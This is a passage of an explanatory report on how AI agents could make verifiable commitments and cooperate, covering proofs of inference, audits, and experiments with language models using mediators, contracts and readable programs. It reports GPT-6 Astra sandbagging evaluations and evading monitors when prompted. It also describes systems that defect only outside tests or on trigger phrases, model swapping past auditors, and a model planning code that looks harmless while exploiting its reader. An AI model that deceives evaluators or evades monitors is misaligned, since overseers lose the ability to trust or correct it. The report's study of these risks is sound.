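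Column can tell from the system itself exactly what it will do only when both sides know the exact input in advance and the system has no randomness left. Column can then run the system on that input and see what it does. For instance, the input could contain only the two systems' published texts. But a decision that simple does not need a large model, since a short program like CliqueBot could make it. Owners want an AI system when the task calls for judgement, and for most such tasks nobody can write down the input beforehand.

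### Proving which system made the move

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a file. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same fingerprint. If Row publishes the hash of her system before the game, she can't later claim that she had promised a different system. The counterparty can't tell from the hash what the system does or whether Row will run it.

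Hardware attestation deals with the second problem. A chip with a built-in secret key measures the software loaded onto it and signs the result, so Column can check that the promised system is in place before anyone moves. The performance overhead is low. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) cites measurements on an H100, a graphics processor widely used for AI, in which the protected mode reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. But Column has to trust the chip's manufacturer and believe that Row, who may have the chip in her own building, cannot tamper with it.

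A cryptographic proof of inference removes the need for that trust. Row's computer produces the output along with a proof that the committed weights gave this output for this input. Until recently, such proofs were far too slow. *DiFR* (2025) reports that one system took about 2,646 seconds per token (a word or piece of a word) on a model with 7 billion parameters. It reports that another took 803 seconds per pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and extrapolates that proving a 2,000-token answer would take 18 days.

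Two systems from November 2026 are much faster. The one in Solberg's *Sable* (2026) proves a whole reply at once, which Solberg estimates is 40 to 64 times faster per parameter and token than the 13-billion-parameter system. The other is FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and its collaborators, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

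| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5-32B (32 billion parameters) | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion, about 17 billion of them active per token) |
| Tokens covered by one proof | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Speed on one GPU | 44 tokens per second | about 110 tokens per second |
| Cost compared with running the model | 41 to 50 times | 72 to 94 times |
| Size of proof | 135 MiB | 19 MB |
| Time to check | 19 seconds on one processor core | 21 seconds on one processor thread |
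| Keeps the weights secret | No | Yes |

The overhead ratios use different baselines and hardware, so they do not show that one system is more efficient. Either overhead is a heavy burden for an ordinary chatbot but hardly matters in a one-shot game, because Row has to prove only one decision. Solberg puts the price of a proof for a 4,096-token request at 6.4 cents.

A machine that runs the game could accept Row's move only if it comes with a valid proof. Row could then keep the system on her own computer but couldn't substitute another one. The players would also need to trust the operator less than in the previous section. Row could still submit nothing when she dislikes the result, so she would have to leave a deposit that she loses if no proof arrives.

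The proof must also fix the random numbers. Suppose Row's system cooperates 95% of the time. If Row can rerun it freely, she will get a defection after 20 attempts on average, and she can submit that run with a valid proof. Sable covers this case because its proof includes a random seed that Row did not choose. According to Solberg, FlashProve does not check sampling.

Both systems prove an integer version of the model, because ordinary floating-point arithmetic can give slightly different results on different hardware. This version does not behave identically to the original. In Sable, the integer model's top choice of token matches the original's at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 ordinary replies matched FlashProve's integer model at every position. Row therefore has to play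 the game with the integer version, and any tests Column relies on must use it too. Ticong also notes that FlashProve is labelled an unmaintained research artefact in its code repository, and that Anthropic has not announced any use of it in its commercial services.

A faster alternative is to check a small sample of the computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which the server commits to every intermediate value. The client then picks a random path from the output back to the input and checks each step along it. This takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but reveals some of the model's internal values. The formal guarantee applies only if the server substitutes a model that behaves very differently, but a cheating owner would more likely use a copy of the promised model with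 a few changes.

Anchuri and colleagues recommend the method for settings with repeated queries, or with penalties for a server that gets caught. A one-shot game has no repeated queries, so it must rely on penalties. If a check catches a substitution with probability *d*, Row's deposit must exceed 2/*d* to outweigh the 2 she gains by exploiting a cooperator. With a 10% chance of detection, the deposit must exceed 20.

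### Proving how a system was trained, or how it scores

A proof of training shows that running a declared procedure on declared data produced a given set of weights. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compiles figures for earlier systems, which require a very large amount of computation. One of them, Kaizen, takes 882 seconds to prove each training step of an image model with 10 million parameters.

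Fine-tuning, or adjusting an existing model, is easier to prove if the trainer changes only a small set of added parameters. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds of proving per step, depending on how many parameters the trainer adds. At that rate, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take two to four days. Checking the combined proof takes about an eighth of a second. Row could start from a public model and prove that she fine-tuned it only on published examples of cooperating with cooperators. That would rule out a hidden training set that rewards defection, but the system might still have learned to look for friendly comments.

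Liang and colleagues prove a result of training instead of the process. The order of the steps is important:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure and which scores are acceptable.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test cases.
4. The trainer proves the score that the committed weights achieve on those cases, without revealing the weights.

Column could be the auditor and use descriptions of opponents as test cases, with the correct action for each. Row couldn't tune her system to the tests, because she would have to commit before seeing them. The estimated proving time for 512 tokens is 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds at 13 billion. These figures add up separate benchmarks of the main operations, run on synthetic data, so a complete proof may take longer. Liang and colleagues warn against reading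 such a certificate as a broader guarantee about a model's safety.

Of all these proofs, testing gives the most direct evidence of the system's disposition. If Row's system makes the right choice in all 300 test games, and the real game is drawn at random from the same kind of game, Column can be 95% confident that the chance of a wrong choice is at most about 1%. Even much weaker evidence can support cooperation, such as the report in an earlier section that catches just over half of defectors. But the real game may not be such a random draw. As with the tested programs in an earlier section, Row could submit a system that defects only outside the tests, for instance when its input contains a certain phrase or after a certain date.

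### How much do tests and written reasoning reveal?

A system may also behave differently in tests without anyone having planned it. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise tests "evaluation awareness". Suppose a system defects whenever it takes a situation to be real, and it recognises each test with probability 95%, independently of the others. It would pass all of 100 tests 0.6% of the time. At 99%, it would pass them all 37% of the time, and if all the tests share some feature that the real game lacks, it might pass every time. In that case, adding more tests of the same kind wouldn't protect Column, but more realistic tests might.

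Another source of evidence is the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act. If Row's system wrote "Column will cooperate, so I should defect", a monitor could catch it. This works only if the written reasoning reflects what the system will do.

The evidence that an AI system's objectives can be shown to a counterparty got weaker in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and on certain sabotage tasks it sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors. The model card calls the decrease in monitorability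 "substantial", as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

OpenAI gives several reasons not to overstate this. Most of the evasion happened because the testers asked for it. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside innocent-looking text, which suggests it can evade monitors mainly on tasks that need little reasoning.

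These points are more reassuring for OpenAI than they would be for Column. OpenAI wants to know whether its model will turn against its instructions, so it has less to worry about if the model evades monitoring only on request. Column has to worry about Row, who gains 2 from a successful deception and can give her system any instructions she likes. The relevant tests for Column are therefore those in which someone told Astra to hide its intentions. Defecting in a one-shot dilemma also takes very little reasoning, and a system that is aligned in the sense of doing what its owner wants will defect if its owner wants it to.

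Models' reasoning may become harder to read. Astra uses an architecture called a looped Transformer, and Fortune (2026) reports that the precedent alarmed several safety experts more than the effect on Astra did. They feared that other companies would take the technique further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for readable reasoning.

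OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, is the obvious candidate. If researchers could find the part of a network that determines whether it cooperates, and show that nothing else can override that part, they could tell how the system would behave without relying on a sample of test cases. This would also expose a secret trigger phrase. But to certify a system whose owner is trying to hide something, researchers would have to find everything that affects the decision, which is much harder than finding one thing that does.

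An outside auditor can combine these methods by examining the weights in private and telling Column only the conclusion. This protects Row's secrets if the auditor is discreet, and Column can rely on the conclusion if the auditor is competent and Row cannot bribe it. The auditor also needs to know that Row will use the system it examined. Anchuri and colleagues mention "fairwashing", in which a provider shows auditors an unbiased model and serves users a biased one. A hash taken during the audit, followed by a proof of inference for the actual move, would prevent this kind of switch. The auditor's judgement about what the system will do would then be the weakest part of the arrangement.

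### Transparency as a basis for cooperation

Several researchers have argued that AI systems could cooperate better than people because they can be more transparent. Two research agendas from 2020 helped establish the topic. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, by Dafoe and colleagues, treats the abilities to understand others and to make credible commitments as basic ingredients of cooperation. Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* focuses more on how advanced systems might avoid destructive conflict, and credible commitment is one of its main subjects.

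DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, ask what players could achieve with extreme transparency and reliable commitments. They acknowledge that current systems lack these abilities and present their answer as an upper bound. Their model also lets players have private information, as each side in a negotiation usually does about its own position. The games in the earlier sections mostly left this out, and in the dilemma both players know all the payoffs.

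Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, showed that conditional commitments in that case let players reach any feasible payoffs that meet two conditions. The first is a version of individual rationality, in which each player, knowing only her own information, expects at least as much as the others could hold her to. The second is incentive compatibility, which means that no player would gain by pretending to have different information.

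Incentive compatibility can rule out every peaceful outcome. DiGiovanni and Clifton give an example in which two countries dispute a territory. In a version with illustrative numbers, the territory is worth 100 to whoever holds it, and each side loses 10 if they fight. Country 2's army is either strong, with a 70% chance of winning, or weak, with a 30% chance. Country 2 knows which, while country 1 thinks there is a 40% chance that the army is strong. Country 1 proposes a split, and they fight if country 2 refuses.

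A strong country 2 expects 70 − 10 = 60 from war, and a weak one expects 20. If country 1 offers 60, both types accept, and country 1 keeps 40. If it offers 20, only a weak country 2 accepts. Country 1 then gets 80 from a weak opponent and 20 from a war with a strong one, for an average of 56. Country 1 therefore offers 20 and fights if country 2 is strong.

Commitments alone do not help here. If country 1 cannot check country 2's strength, any split that is certain to avoid war must give a weak country 2 the same share as a strong one, because a weak country 2 would otherwise claim to be strong. A strong country 2 will not accept less than 60, which leaves country 1 with at most 40. Country 1 would do better by always fighting, which would give it 44 on average.

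### Disclosure with conditions attached

A strong country 2 could remedy this by letting inspectors in. But suppose the inspectors would also discover a weak point, which could be in either of two places. If country 1 attacks the right place, it gains 10 and country 2 loses 20. If it attacks the wrong place, it loses 30, so it does not attack without knowing where the weak point is. The table shows what happens if country 2 is strong.

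| | Country 1 gets | Country 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| No inspection: low offer, then war | 20 | 60 |
| Unconditional inspection: offer of 60, then an attack on the weak point | 50 | 40 |
| Inspection on condition that country 1 offers 70 and does not attack | 30 | 70 |

Country 2 won't admit inspectors unconditionally, because it would get 40 instead of 60. If it can make the inspection depend on a binding commitment by country 1, both countries do better than they would in a war. A weak country 2 gains nothing by asking for the same deal, since the inspectors would find that it is weak.

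DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that players no longer need incentive compatibility if they can disclose their private information verifiably and can make both their disclosures and their actions depend on the other side's commitment device. Every feasible payoff that meets Forges's other condition can then occur in equilibrium, including all the efficient ones. Each player's device discloses her information and carries out the agreed plan if the other side has the expected device. Otherwise it punishes the other side, and it must withhold the information because some punishments only work on a player who remains uninformed. The contracts of Peters and Szentes support fewer outcomes because they disclose private information unconditionally.

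Conditional disclosure can also help when the secret is not itself dangerous. In another of their examples, two firms bid for a good and both must pay their bids, whoever wins. Each firm's value for the good is a random number between 0 and 1, which it can disclose before bidding. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its value, and a firm with value *s* expects a profit of *s*²/2. With conditional disclosure, the firms can agree that the one with the lower value bids nothing and the other bids a token amount. The expected profit is then almost *s*², so a firm with a value of 0.8 expects nearly 0.64 instead of 0.32. The gain comes at the expense of whoever collects the bids.

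Devices that recognise only each other are as brittle as CliqueBot, so DiGiovanni and Clifton also build a program that responds to the other program's behaviour. It extends Oesterheld's simulation program, and normally discloses its owner's information only if a simulation shows that the other program also discloses and then acts as agreed. With a small probability ε, it discloses without checking. The programs share a random source, so either all of them skip the check or none do.

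An opponent who means to misuse the information still gets it with probability ε, through the unchecked disclosures. In the example of the two countries, an ε of 1% lowers country 2's average payoff by only 0.2, but the owner of a secret worth 1,000 units would lose 10 on average, more than any payoff in the dilemma.

If country 2 could show its strength without showing its weak point, it wouldn't need conditions. A strong country would prove its strength, and country 1 would conclude that a country offering no proof was weak. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI systems may be more like a country that can't show its strength without also showing its weak point. If a neural network has no cleanly separated parts, its owner may have to reveal all of its parameters to reveal anything about the network's objectives, and some of what she reveals may be exploitable.

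Zero-knowledge proofs could change this, because they establish one fact about a system while hiding the rest. Row could prove that her weights achieve a certain score on Column's tests, much as a military inspection could be limited to the strength of an army. If such proofs became convincing and easy to produce, Column could treat an owner who refused to give one as a likely defector. At present, Row might refuse because she cannot produce the proof, so Column can infer much less from her refusal.

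### What openness costs

Suppose Row gives Column her weights. An honest Column uses them to check that her system will cooperate, and both get 3. A dishonest Column looks for an input that tricks the system into cooperating while Column defects. If Column is honest with probability *h*, and a dishonest Column succeeds with probability *f*, then compared with the 1 she would get from mutual defection, Row gains on average

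2*h* − (1 − *h*)*f*.

Even if a dishonest Column always succeeds, this is positive as long as *h* is more than one third. Exploitation lowers Row's payoff by only 1 in the dilemma, because she would have got little anyway. In a game where being exploited is much worse, she would need far more confidence that Column is honest.

Revealing the weights may do a player much more harm than being exploited once. Row can gain at most 2 from openness in this game, so she should keep her weights private if she would lose more than that from Column using them elsewhere. Proofs can also leak secrets. Solberg estimates that a system like Sable would reveal a closed model's weights after about 20,000 proofs, and recommends it in its present form for models whose weights are already public. FlashProve's proofs hide the weights. According to Help Net Security, one commitment takes 39 minutes to prepare and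 covers roughly 16 million requests.

Preventing Row from swapping the system also makes it harder for her to improve it. Fixing even a harmless fault changes the hash, and Column cannot tell from the new hash whether she has repaired the system or replaced it with a defector. Row then has to repeat the tests or the audit after every update. Developers who update their models often may find this more burdensome than the proofs.

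Row can reduce all these drawbacks by showing Column only part of her system. Her private system could do the analysis and negotiate, while a short public program makes the final choice and cooperates only if Column has committed to the same program. Column would then have to understand only a few lines of code, and Row could improve the private system whenever she liked. This works when a single act, such as releasing a payment, decides the game. An agent that manages a joint project for months has many small opportunities to defect, and a public program cannot block them all without taking over most of the agent's work.

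## What happens when people and AI systems are given such commitments?

The theory assumes that players recognise a useful commitment, adopt it, and expect the other side to respond to it. Experimenters can test this by giving players a commitment and watching what they do. Some players might have cooperated anyway, so the experiment also needs a control condition in which similar players face the same game without a commitment, or with one that the other side cannot see.

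### People who act through agents

The Fershtman and Gneezy experiment cited earlier used the ultimatum game. A proposer suggests how to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. In theory, only the responder needs an agent to commit, because the proposer moves first and is already bound by the offer. This is also the case in the bargaining game from the first section.

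Yet Fershtman and Gneezy found that proposers also got a larger share when they used a delegate, whether delegation was mandatory or optional. They conclude that delegation must have some effect besides commitment. Perhaps responders are less inclined to punish a low offer when a delegate made it. A principal who does better after hiring an agent may therefore have gained from something other than the contract's power to commit.

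Responders got a smaller share from hidden delegation. This supports the same caution, because the proposers' expectations about the delegates could not have come from reading a contract.

Agents may also make agreement harder. Schotter, Zheng and Snyder (2000) note in *Bargaining through agents* that face-to-face bargaining is very efficient in the laboratory but often seems to break down elsewhere. They attribute the difference to the use of agents, who usually do the bargaining in real life. *Does Disputing Through Agents Enhance Cooperation* reports that the dominant view of litigation is similar, with lawyers seen as prolonging conflicts and enriching themselves at their clients' expense. The flexible lawyers in the divorce example of Kalai and colleagues avoid this problem only because the model gives them no personal interest in a long dispute.

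Market experiments have had mixed results. Huck and Müller's experienced players came close to the commitment outcome despite noisy observation, but the owners in *Strategic Delegation in Experimental Markets* rarely chose the sales bonus that theory predicts.

The two tasks may require different amounts of reasoning. A follower who sees a leader's output only has to choose a best reply to it. A manager who sees a rival's contract has to work out what the rival will produce, which depends on what the rival expects him to produce. If this explains the difference, people should find it easier to use a commitment to a simple action than a commitment that works through another person's incentives.

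Participants in the ultimatum and duopoly experiments could not use contracts that reward cooperating with cooperators, so the experiments are better evidence about how people respond to delegation than about whether people would use it to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Language models with mediators and contracts

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language models play the same games with devices that can support cooperation and, as a control, without them. They told each model to maximise its own points. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. All date from 2025 or earlier, so newer systems may behave differently.

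One of the four games was a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays 1, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. The prompts did not name the game, and neutral labels replaced "cooperate" and "defect". Tewolde and colleagues tested four kinds of device:

- **Repetition.** The same two players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round.
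- **Reputation.** Players change partners every round but can see a new partner's recent history. In a fuller version, they also see the histories of that partner's earlier partners.
- **Mediator.** Players can hand their move to a public rule that acts according to who else has done so.
- **Contract.** Players agree on payments to each other that depend on their actions.

The mediator is the most similar to the commitment devices of Kalai and colleagues. A good mediator for the dilemma cooperates if both players delegate to it and defects if only one player delegates, so delegating, like hiring the flexible lawyer, is never worse than playing in person.

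A good contract could make cooperation dominant by letting each player who cooperates collect 2 from the other. If both cooperate, the payments cancel out and each still gets 2. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 3 from the game but pays 2, which leaves 1. A player who cooperates with a defector gets 0 from the game and 2 from the contract, which is better than the 1 from mutual defection.

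The models had to design these rules themselves. Each model proposed a mediator or contract, and all the players voted on the proposals. The players then decided whether to delegate to the winning mediator or accept the winning contract. A contract took effect only if everyone accepted it.

In this dilemma, a player who cooperates loses 1 and the other player gains 2. The average payoff is therefore 1 plus the fraction of actions that are cooperative, and payments between players do not change it. We used this to convert the published payoffs into the cooperation rates below. The last column comes from a simulated population in which models that earn more become more common.

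| Device | Cooperation with all six models equally common | Cooperation after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 0% |
| Reputation, fuller history | 36% | not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's history only | 41% | not calculated |
| Repetition | 77% | 98% |
| Mediator | 83% | 100% |
| Contract | 84% | 100% |

The first row is the control, with no device. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time there, which accounts for about 8 of the row's 10 percentage points, while the other models almost always defected. Most of the cooperation in the other rows therefore came from the devices rather than from a prior tendency to cooperate. Selection eliminated cooperation when there was no device and made it nearly universal under repetition, mediators and contracts, which supports this conclusion.

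The models' written reasoning also fits this explanation. GPT-5.2 most often classified it as maximising the model's own payoff or looking for an equilibrium. But written reasoning may not show what determined a choice, so the change in behaviour is stronger evidence.

The control does not rule out another explanation for the cooperation. Models with a mediator or contract also exchanged proposals and voted before they played, which might have helped them cooperate even if the winning proposal had not been binding. In theory it should not, since defection would still be dominant, but GPT-4o did not always choose dominant actions. A condition with proposals and votes but no enforcement would show whether it did help.

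The experiment also tests an easier problem than the delegation game, because its players adopt a single mediator or contract together, whereas Row and Column choose their contracts separately. This difference can matter. Tewolde and colleagues cite Jackson and Wilkie's result that players will not reach cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma when each can bind themselves to make payments without the other's agreement. The models also could not renegotiate, because the experimenters enforced every rule.

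### Where the models depart from the theory

Tewolde and colleagues prove that repetition, the fuller version of reputation, mediators and contracts can all support mutual cooperation in a subgame perfect equilibrium. In practice, the payoffs differed widely. On a scale from 0 (universal defection) to 1 (full cooperation), the average payoff over all four games was 0.80 with contracts, 0.70 with mediators, 0.59 with repetition and 0.23 with the fuller version of reputation.

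These differences show that two devices with the same theoretical guarantee can differ greatly in how easily players use them. The differences are consistent with the theorem, because universal defection remains an equilibrium with every device.

GPT-4o sometimes identified delegating to the mediator as the dominant strategy, but still chose its action at random to "stay unpredictable". Its average payoff in the dilemma with mediators was 1.31, compared with an average of 1.83 across all six models.

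Tewolde and colleagues also varied the chance of another round between 0.7 and 0.9. With reputation, the models unexpectedly cooperated more when the chance was lower, even though they then had less reason to protect their reputations. With repetition, the chance made little difference, which is consistent with the theory because any chance of at least one half is enough to support cooperation in this dilemma.

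The models were fairly good at designing the rules. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least weakly dominant. One good proposal was often enough, since the other players could vote for it. Success rates for mediators were about 22% lower in the three-player public goods game and the traveler's dilemma (a pricing game with more than two actions) than in the two simpler games.

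A contract can also produce cooperation on bad terms. In the public goods game, each player gets 1 if everyone defects and 1.5 if everyone cooperates. With contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged only 0.85, while Qwen3-30B averaged 1.78. Claude's result varied widely across the three runs, so the exact figure is unreliable, but Tewolde and colleagues also describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts. A principal who has a model negotiate the commitment needs that model to recognise bad deals as well as chances to cooperate.

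Unequal terms were already a concern in research on agents that learn by trial and error. Haupt and colleagues studied formal contracts for such agents. According to Tewolde and colleagues, some of these contracts rule out inefficient equilibrium outcomes but can distribute the benefits unequally.

### Language models that write and read programs

Earlier attempts to get programs to cooperate by reading each other's code had little success. In the 2013 tournament, the best programs ignored their opponents' code. Glass reports that a successor tournament used a programming language with a built-in, safe way to run an opponent's program, so entrants did not have to analyse code themselves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite a later study in which reinforcement learning agents could see each other's policies but did not settle on cooperation.

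Language models are better at reading code. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner gave a range of models 239 human-written strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. They removed the comments and replaced the names in the code with meaningless strings so that the models could not recognise famous strategies by name. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best model in this test, was right 84% of the time.

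The formulas from the section on noisy contracts suggest that this could be accurate enough. Suppose a program uses such a model to read its opponent, and the model misclassifies 16% of cooperative programs and 16% of defectors. Two principals with cooperative programs would each average about 2.81, while a defector would average 1.64.

But an unconditional cooperator passes the benchmark's test as easily as a program that punishes defection, so a principal cannot learn from the result whether she could safely exploit the other side. The strategies' writers were also not trying to fool the reader, whereas a principal who wanted to defect would be.

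Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had the model Kimi-K2 write programs for both players. The programs played ten stages of ten rounds of the dilemma each, and could read each other's current code. Before writing each new program, the model could see the opponent's previous one and the history of play. Some players were told only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to use deception where it helped. Each pairing had ten independent runs.

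The programs used their opponents' code most in the first stage. After that, they relied increasingly on the history of play and became simpler, often turning into variants of tit for tat. That strategy works without access to the opponent's code, so repeated play may have produced much of the cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner do not report a comparison with hidden code, which would show how much transparency added.

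The simulations by Duclaux and colleagues do include such a comparison, but no language model had to write or interpret the programs.

The deceptive players did not do much better than their opponents. But in a different game, where players collect coins on a grid, one of them showed how a program might mislead a reader. It planned to predict the opponent's next move while making its code look like a simple rule for chasing the nearest coin. It proposed copying parts of the opponent's program to make the code look "harmless and familiar".

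Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated selection among the three types of player. In the repeated dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over, depending on the starting mix. In the coin game, the plain score-maximisers displaced both.

A smaller test used DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar programs, even if they aren't exact copies. In ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. However, the prompt had suggested starting with cooperation and using tit for tat if the analysis was inconclusive. The high rate may reflect these instructions more than any success at recognising similar code.

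### Strategies written in plain English

The open-strategy dictator game that Glass introduced replaces programs with short documents. One player, the dictator, either shares a sum of 60 equally with the recipient or takes all of it. A language model makes this decision by applying the dictator's document after reading the recipient's. Each pair plays twice, with the roles reversed the second time.

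Glass assumes that extra money matters less the more a player has. Under this assumption, each player gets 6.87 over the two games if both share and 4.11 if both take. If only one shares, that player gets 3.43 and the other gets 7.55. These payoffs have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma.

Mirror, which shares with a recipient if and only if the recipient would share with it, won against eight other strategies. Selfish, which always takes, came last, just behind Generous, which always shares. Claude Opus 4.6 made the decisions, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 then judged the same 81 pairings. All three models agreed on 76, so the result does not depend much on which model judges.

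The cooperation clearly depends on the documents being visible. A dictator who could not read the recipient's document would gain 0.68 by taking, whoever the recipient was. But Glass chose the field of strategies, and seven of the nine respond to what they read. Mirror earns 2.76 more than Selfish against a conditional cooperator who shares with Mirror but takes from Selfish, and 0.68 less than Selfish against Generous, who shares unconditionally. Selfish would therefore beat Mirror only if the field had more than about four unconditional sharers for every conditional cooperator of this kind. If everyone else is Selfish, though, no strategy does better than Selfish, so universal taking is still an equilibrium.

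The judge's tendency to cooperate also affected the result. When two Mirrors meet, their documents allow them either to both share or to both take, as with any two players who commit to matching each other. The judge chose sharing. Glass attributes this choice to the arena's disposition rather than to the strategies. If the judge had chosen taking in such cases, two copies of the winning strategy would have defected against each other.

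Cooperation coalition and Chivalry both cooperated with cooperators but punished each other. Cooperation coalition takes from anyone who shares with exploiters, including unconditional sharers such as Generous. Chivalry treats each recipient as that recipient would treat an unconditional sharer, so it takes from Cooperation coalition, which takes from it in return. This happened because their rules for treating a third party differed, not because either misread the other's document.

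In a simulated population under strong selection, about 80% of the random starting mixes led to Cooperation coalition surviving and Chivalry almost disappearing, while the other 20% led to the reverse. Generous survived only in the second case, where Chivalry protected it. In both cases, nearly all the survivors shared with everyone else, so the documents made cooperation possible but didn't determine which norm would support it.

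## Which of the many efficient outcomes is chosen?

Two players who want to cooperate can still disagree about the terms. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, but Row could propose a lottery instead. With probability *q*, Row defects while Column cooperates, and otherwise both cooperate. On average, Row gets 3 + 2*q* and Column gets 3 − 3*q*. Column can secure only 1 without an agreement, so any *q* up to 2/3 is worth accepting. Column can propose the same lottery with the roles reversed.

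| Agreement | Row's average | Column's average |
|---|---|---|
| Row defects 2/3 of the time | 4.33 | 1 |
| Row defects 1/3 of the time | 3.67 | 2 |
| Both always cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| Column defects 1/3 of the time | 2 | 3.67 |
| Column defects 2/3 of the time | 1 | 4.33 |

All of these agreements are efficient. The 2010 commitment folk theorem covers them all, along with many inefficient outcomes, so it does not predict which outcome will occur.

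With that theorem's devices, a plan takes effect only if both players name it. Suppose Row names the lottery with *q* = 1/2, which gives Row 4 and Column 1.5, while Column names its mirror image. The plans differ, so both devices defect and each player gets 1.

If the players consider only these two plans, there are three equilibria: both name Row's plan, both name Column's, or both choose at random. In the random equilibrium, each player names their favourite six times in seven. They agree only 24% of the time, and each gets an average payoff of 1.43.

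A more flexible device could accept any plan that gives its owner at least a set minimum. This helps if both owners set low minimums. But if Row's minimum is 4 and Column's is 3, no plan satisfies both.

### Talking before signing

Kalai and colleagues describe a buyer and a seller in a real estate office that stocks many contracts. The sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They find it hard to imagine the parties doing so without communication, but think it fairly likely if the parties can talk first, even though nothing they say is binding.

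Talk works here because a player who expects the other to sign a particular contract does best to sign it too. Once they agree on a contract, neither has a reason to back out. But they still have to agree on one, and Row wants to persuade Column to accept the plan that gives Row a payoff of 4.

The players may choose a focal point, meaning an outcome that stands out to both of them. In the dilemma, mutual cooperation is an obvious one because it treats the players equally, needs no lottery and gives the largest total payoff. In a less symmetric game, these reasons can favour different outcomes. Suppose mutual cooperation gave Column 4.5 instead of 3. Column could argue for both always cooperating, while Row could argue for equal payoffs, which would require Row to defect 23% of the time and would give each player about 3.46.

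### Building a fair lottery into the contract

Some games have no equal outcome to serve as a focal point. In the insist-or-yield game of Kalai and colleagues, for example, two players compete for an item they cannot divide.

| | Column insists | Column yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Row insists** | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| **Row yields** | 2, 3 | 0, 0 |

Without a contract, each player insists 60% of the time in the only symmetric equilibrium. Somebody gets the item in only 48% of cases, and each player's average payoff is 1.2.

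The sealed envelopes described earlier do much better, because a player who encloses a 1 or a 2 with equal probability is guaranteed 2.5 on average.

This guarantee applies only if both players have signed that contract. Row could instead propose a version with the numbers 1 to 3, in which two of the three possible remainders favour Row, so that Row would average 2.67 and Column 2.33. Neither player could manipulate that lottery either, so the fairness comes from the players' choice of contract. An even chance is at least an obvious choice when the item has to go to one of them.

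In the dilemma, players with conflicting plans could toss a coin to decide whose plan to use. With the two plans above, each would average 2.75 instead of 1. But if the players knew about the coin toss in advance, each would propose the allowed plan that most favors them, since a plan that is better for Row raises Row's average whatever Column proposes. If every plan has to give both players at least 1, each would then average 2.67, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation but still far more than the 1 from mutual defection.

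### Committing step by step

Players might also narrow down the outcomes gradually. In *Dynamic commitment games, efficiency and coordination* (Dutta and Ishii, 2016), two players go through rounds of commitment before they play a game. In each round, a player can permanently give up some actions at a small cost, wait, or give up the ability to make further commitments. The rounds end when nobody gives up any more actions. If players don't randomise during these rounds, the outcome is unique and efficient in two classes of games. One includes pure coordination games, where both players rank all outcomes in the same order, and the other includes the stag hunt.

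An earlier version, *Coordinating by Not Committing* (2013), gives this example of a stag hunt:

| | Column plays *a* | Column plays *b* |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays *a*** | 100, 100 | 20, 90 |
| **Row plays *b*** | 90, 20 | 80, 80 |

Both players choosing *b* is an equilibrium of this game. Suppose they expect this outcome, and giving up an action lowers a player's payoff by 1. Row can give up *b*, after which Column does best by playing *a*, and Row gets 99 instead of 80. The players also cannot both commit to *b* in the same round, because each would avoid the loss by leaving the commitment to the other. They therefore end up playing *a* without having to give anything up, because having the option is enough.

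This could help the agents from an earlier section whose target contracts pay 3.01 for mutual cooperation. Their wages form a stag hunt, so they might get stuck defecting. The theorem implies that they would cooperate if each could publicly rule out actions in rounds like these, at a cost of less than 0.005 wage units.

It does not help their principals choose a lottery, because Row and Column rank the lotteries differently. For the same reason, the theorem does not apply to the insist-or-yield game.

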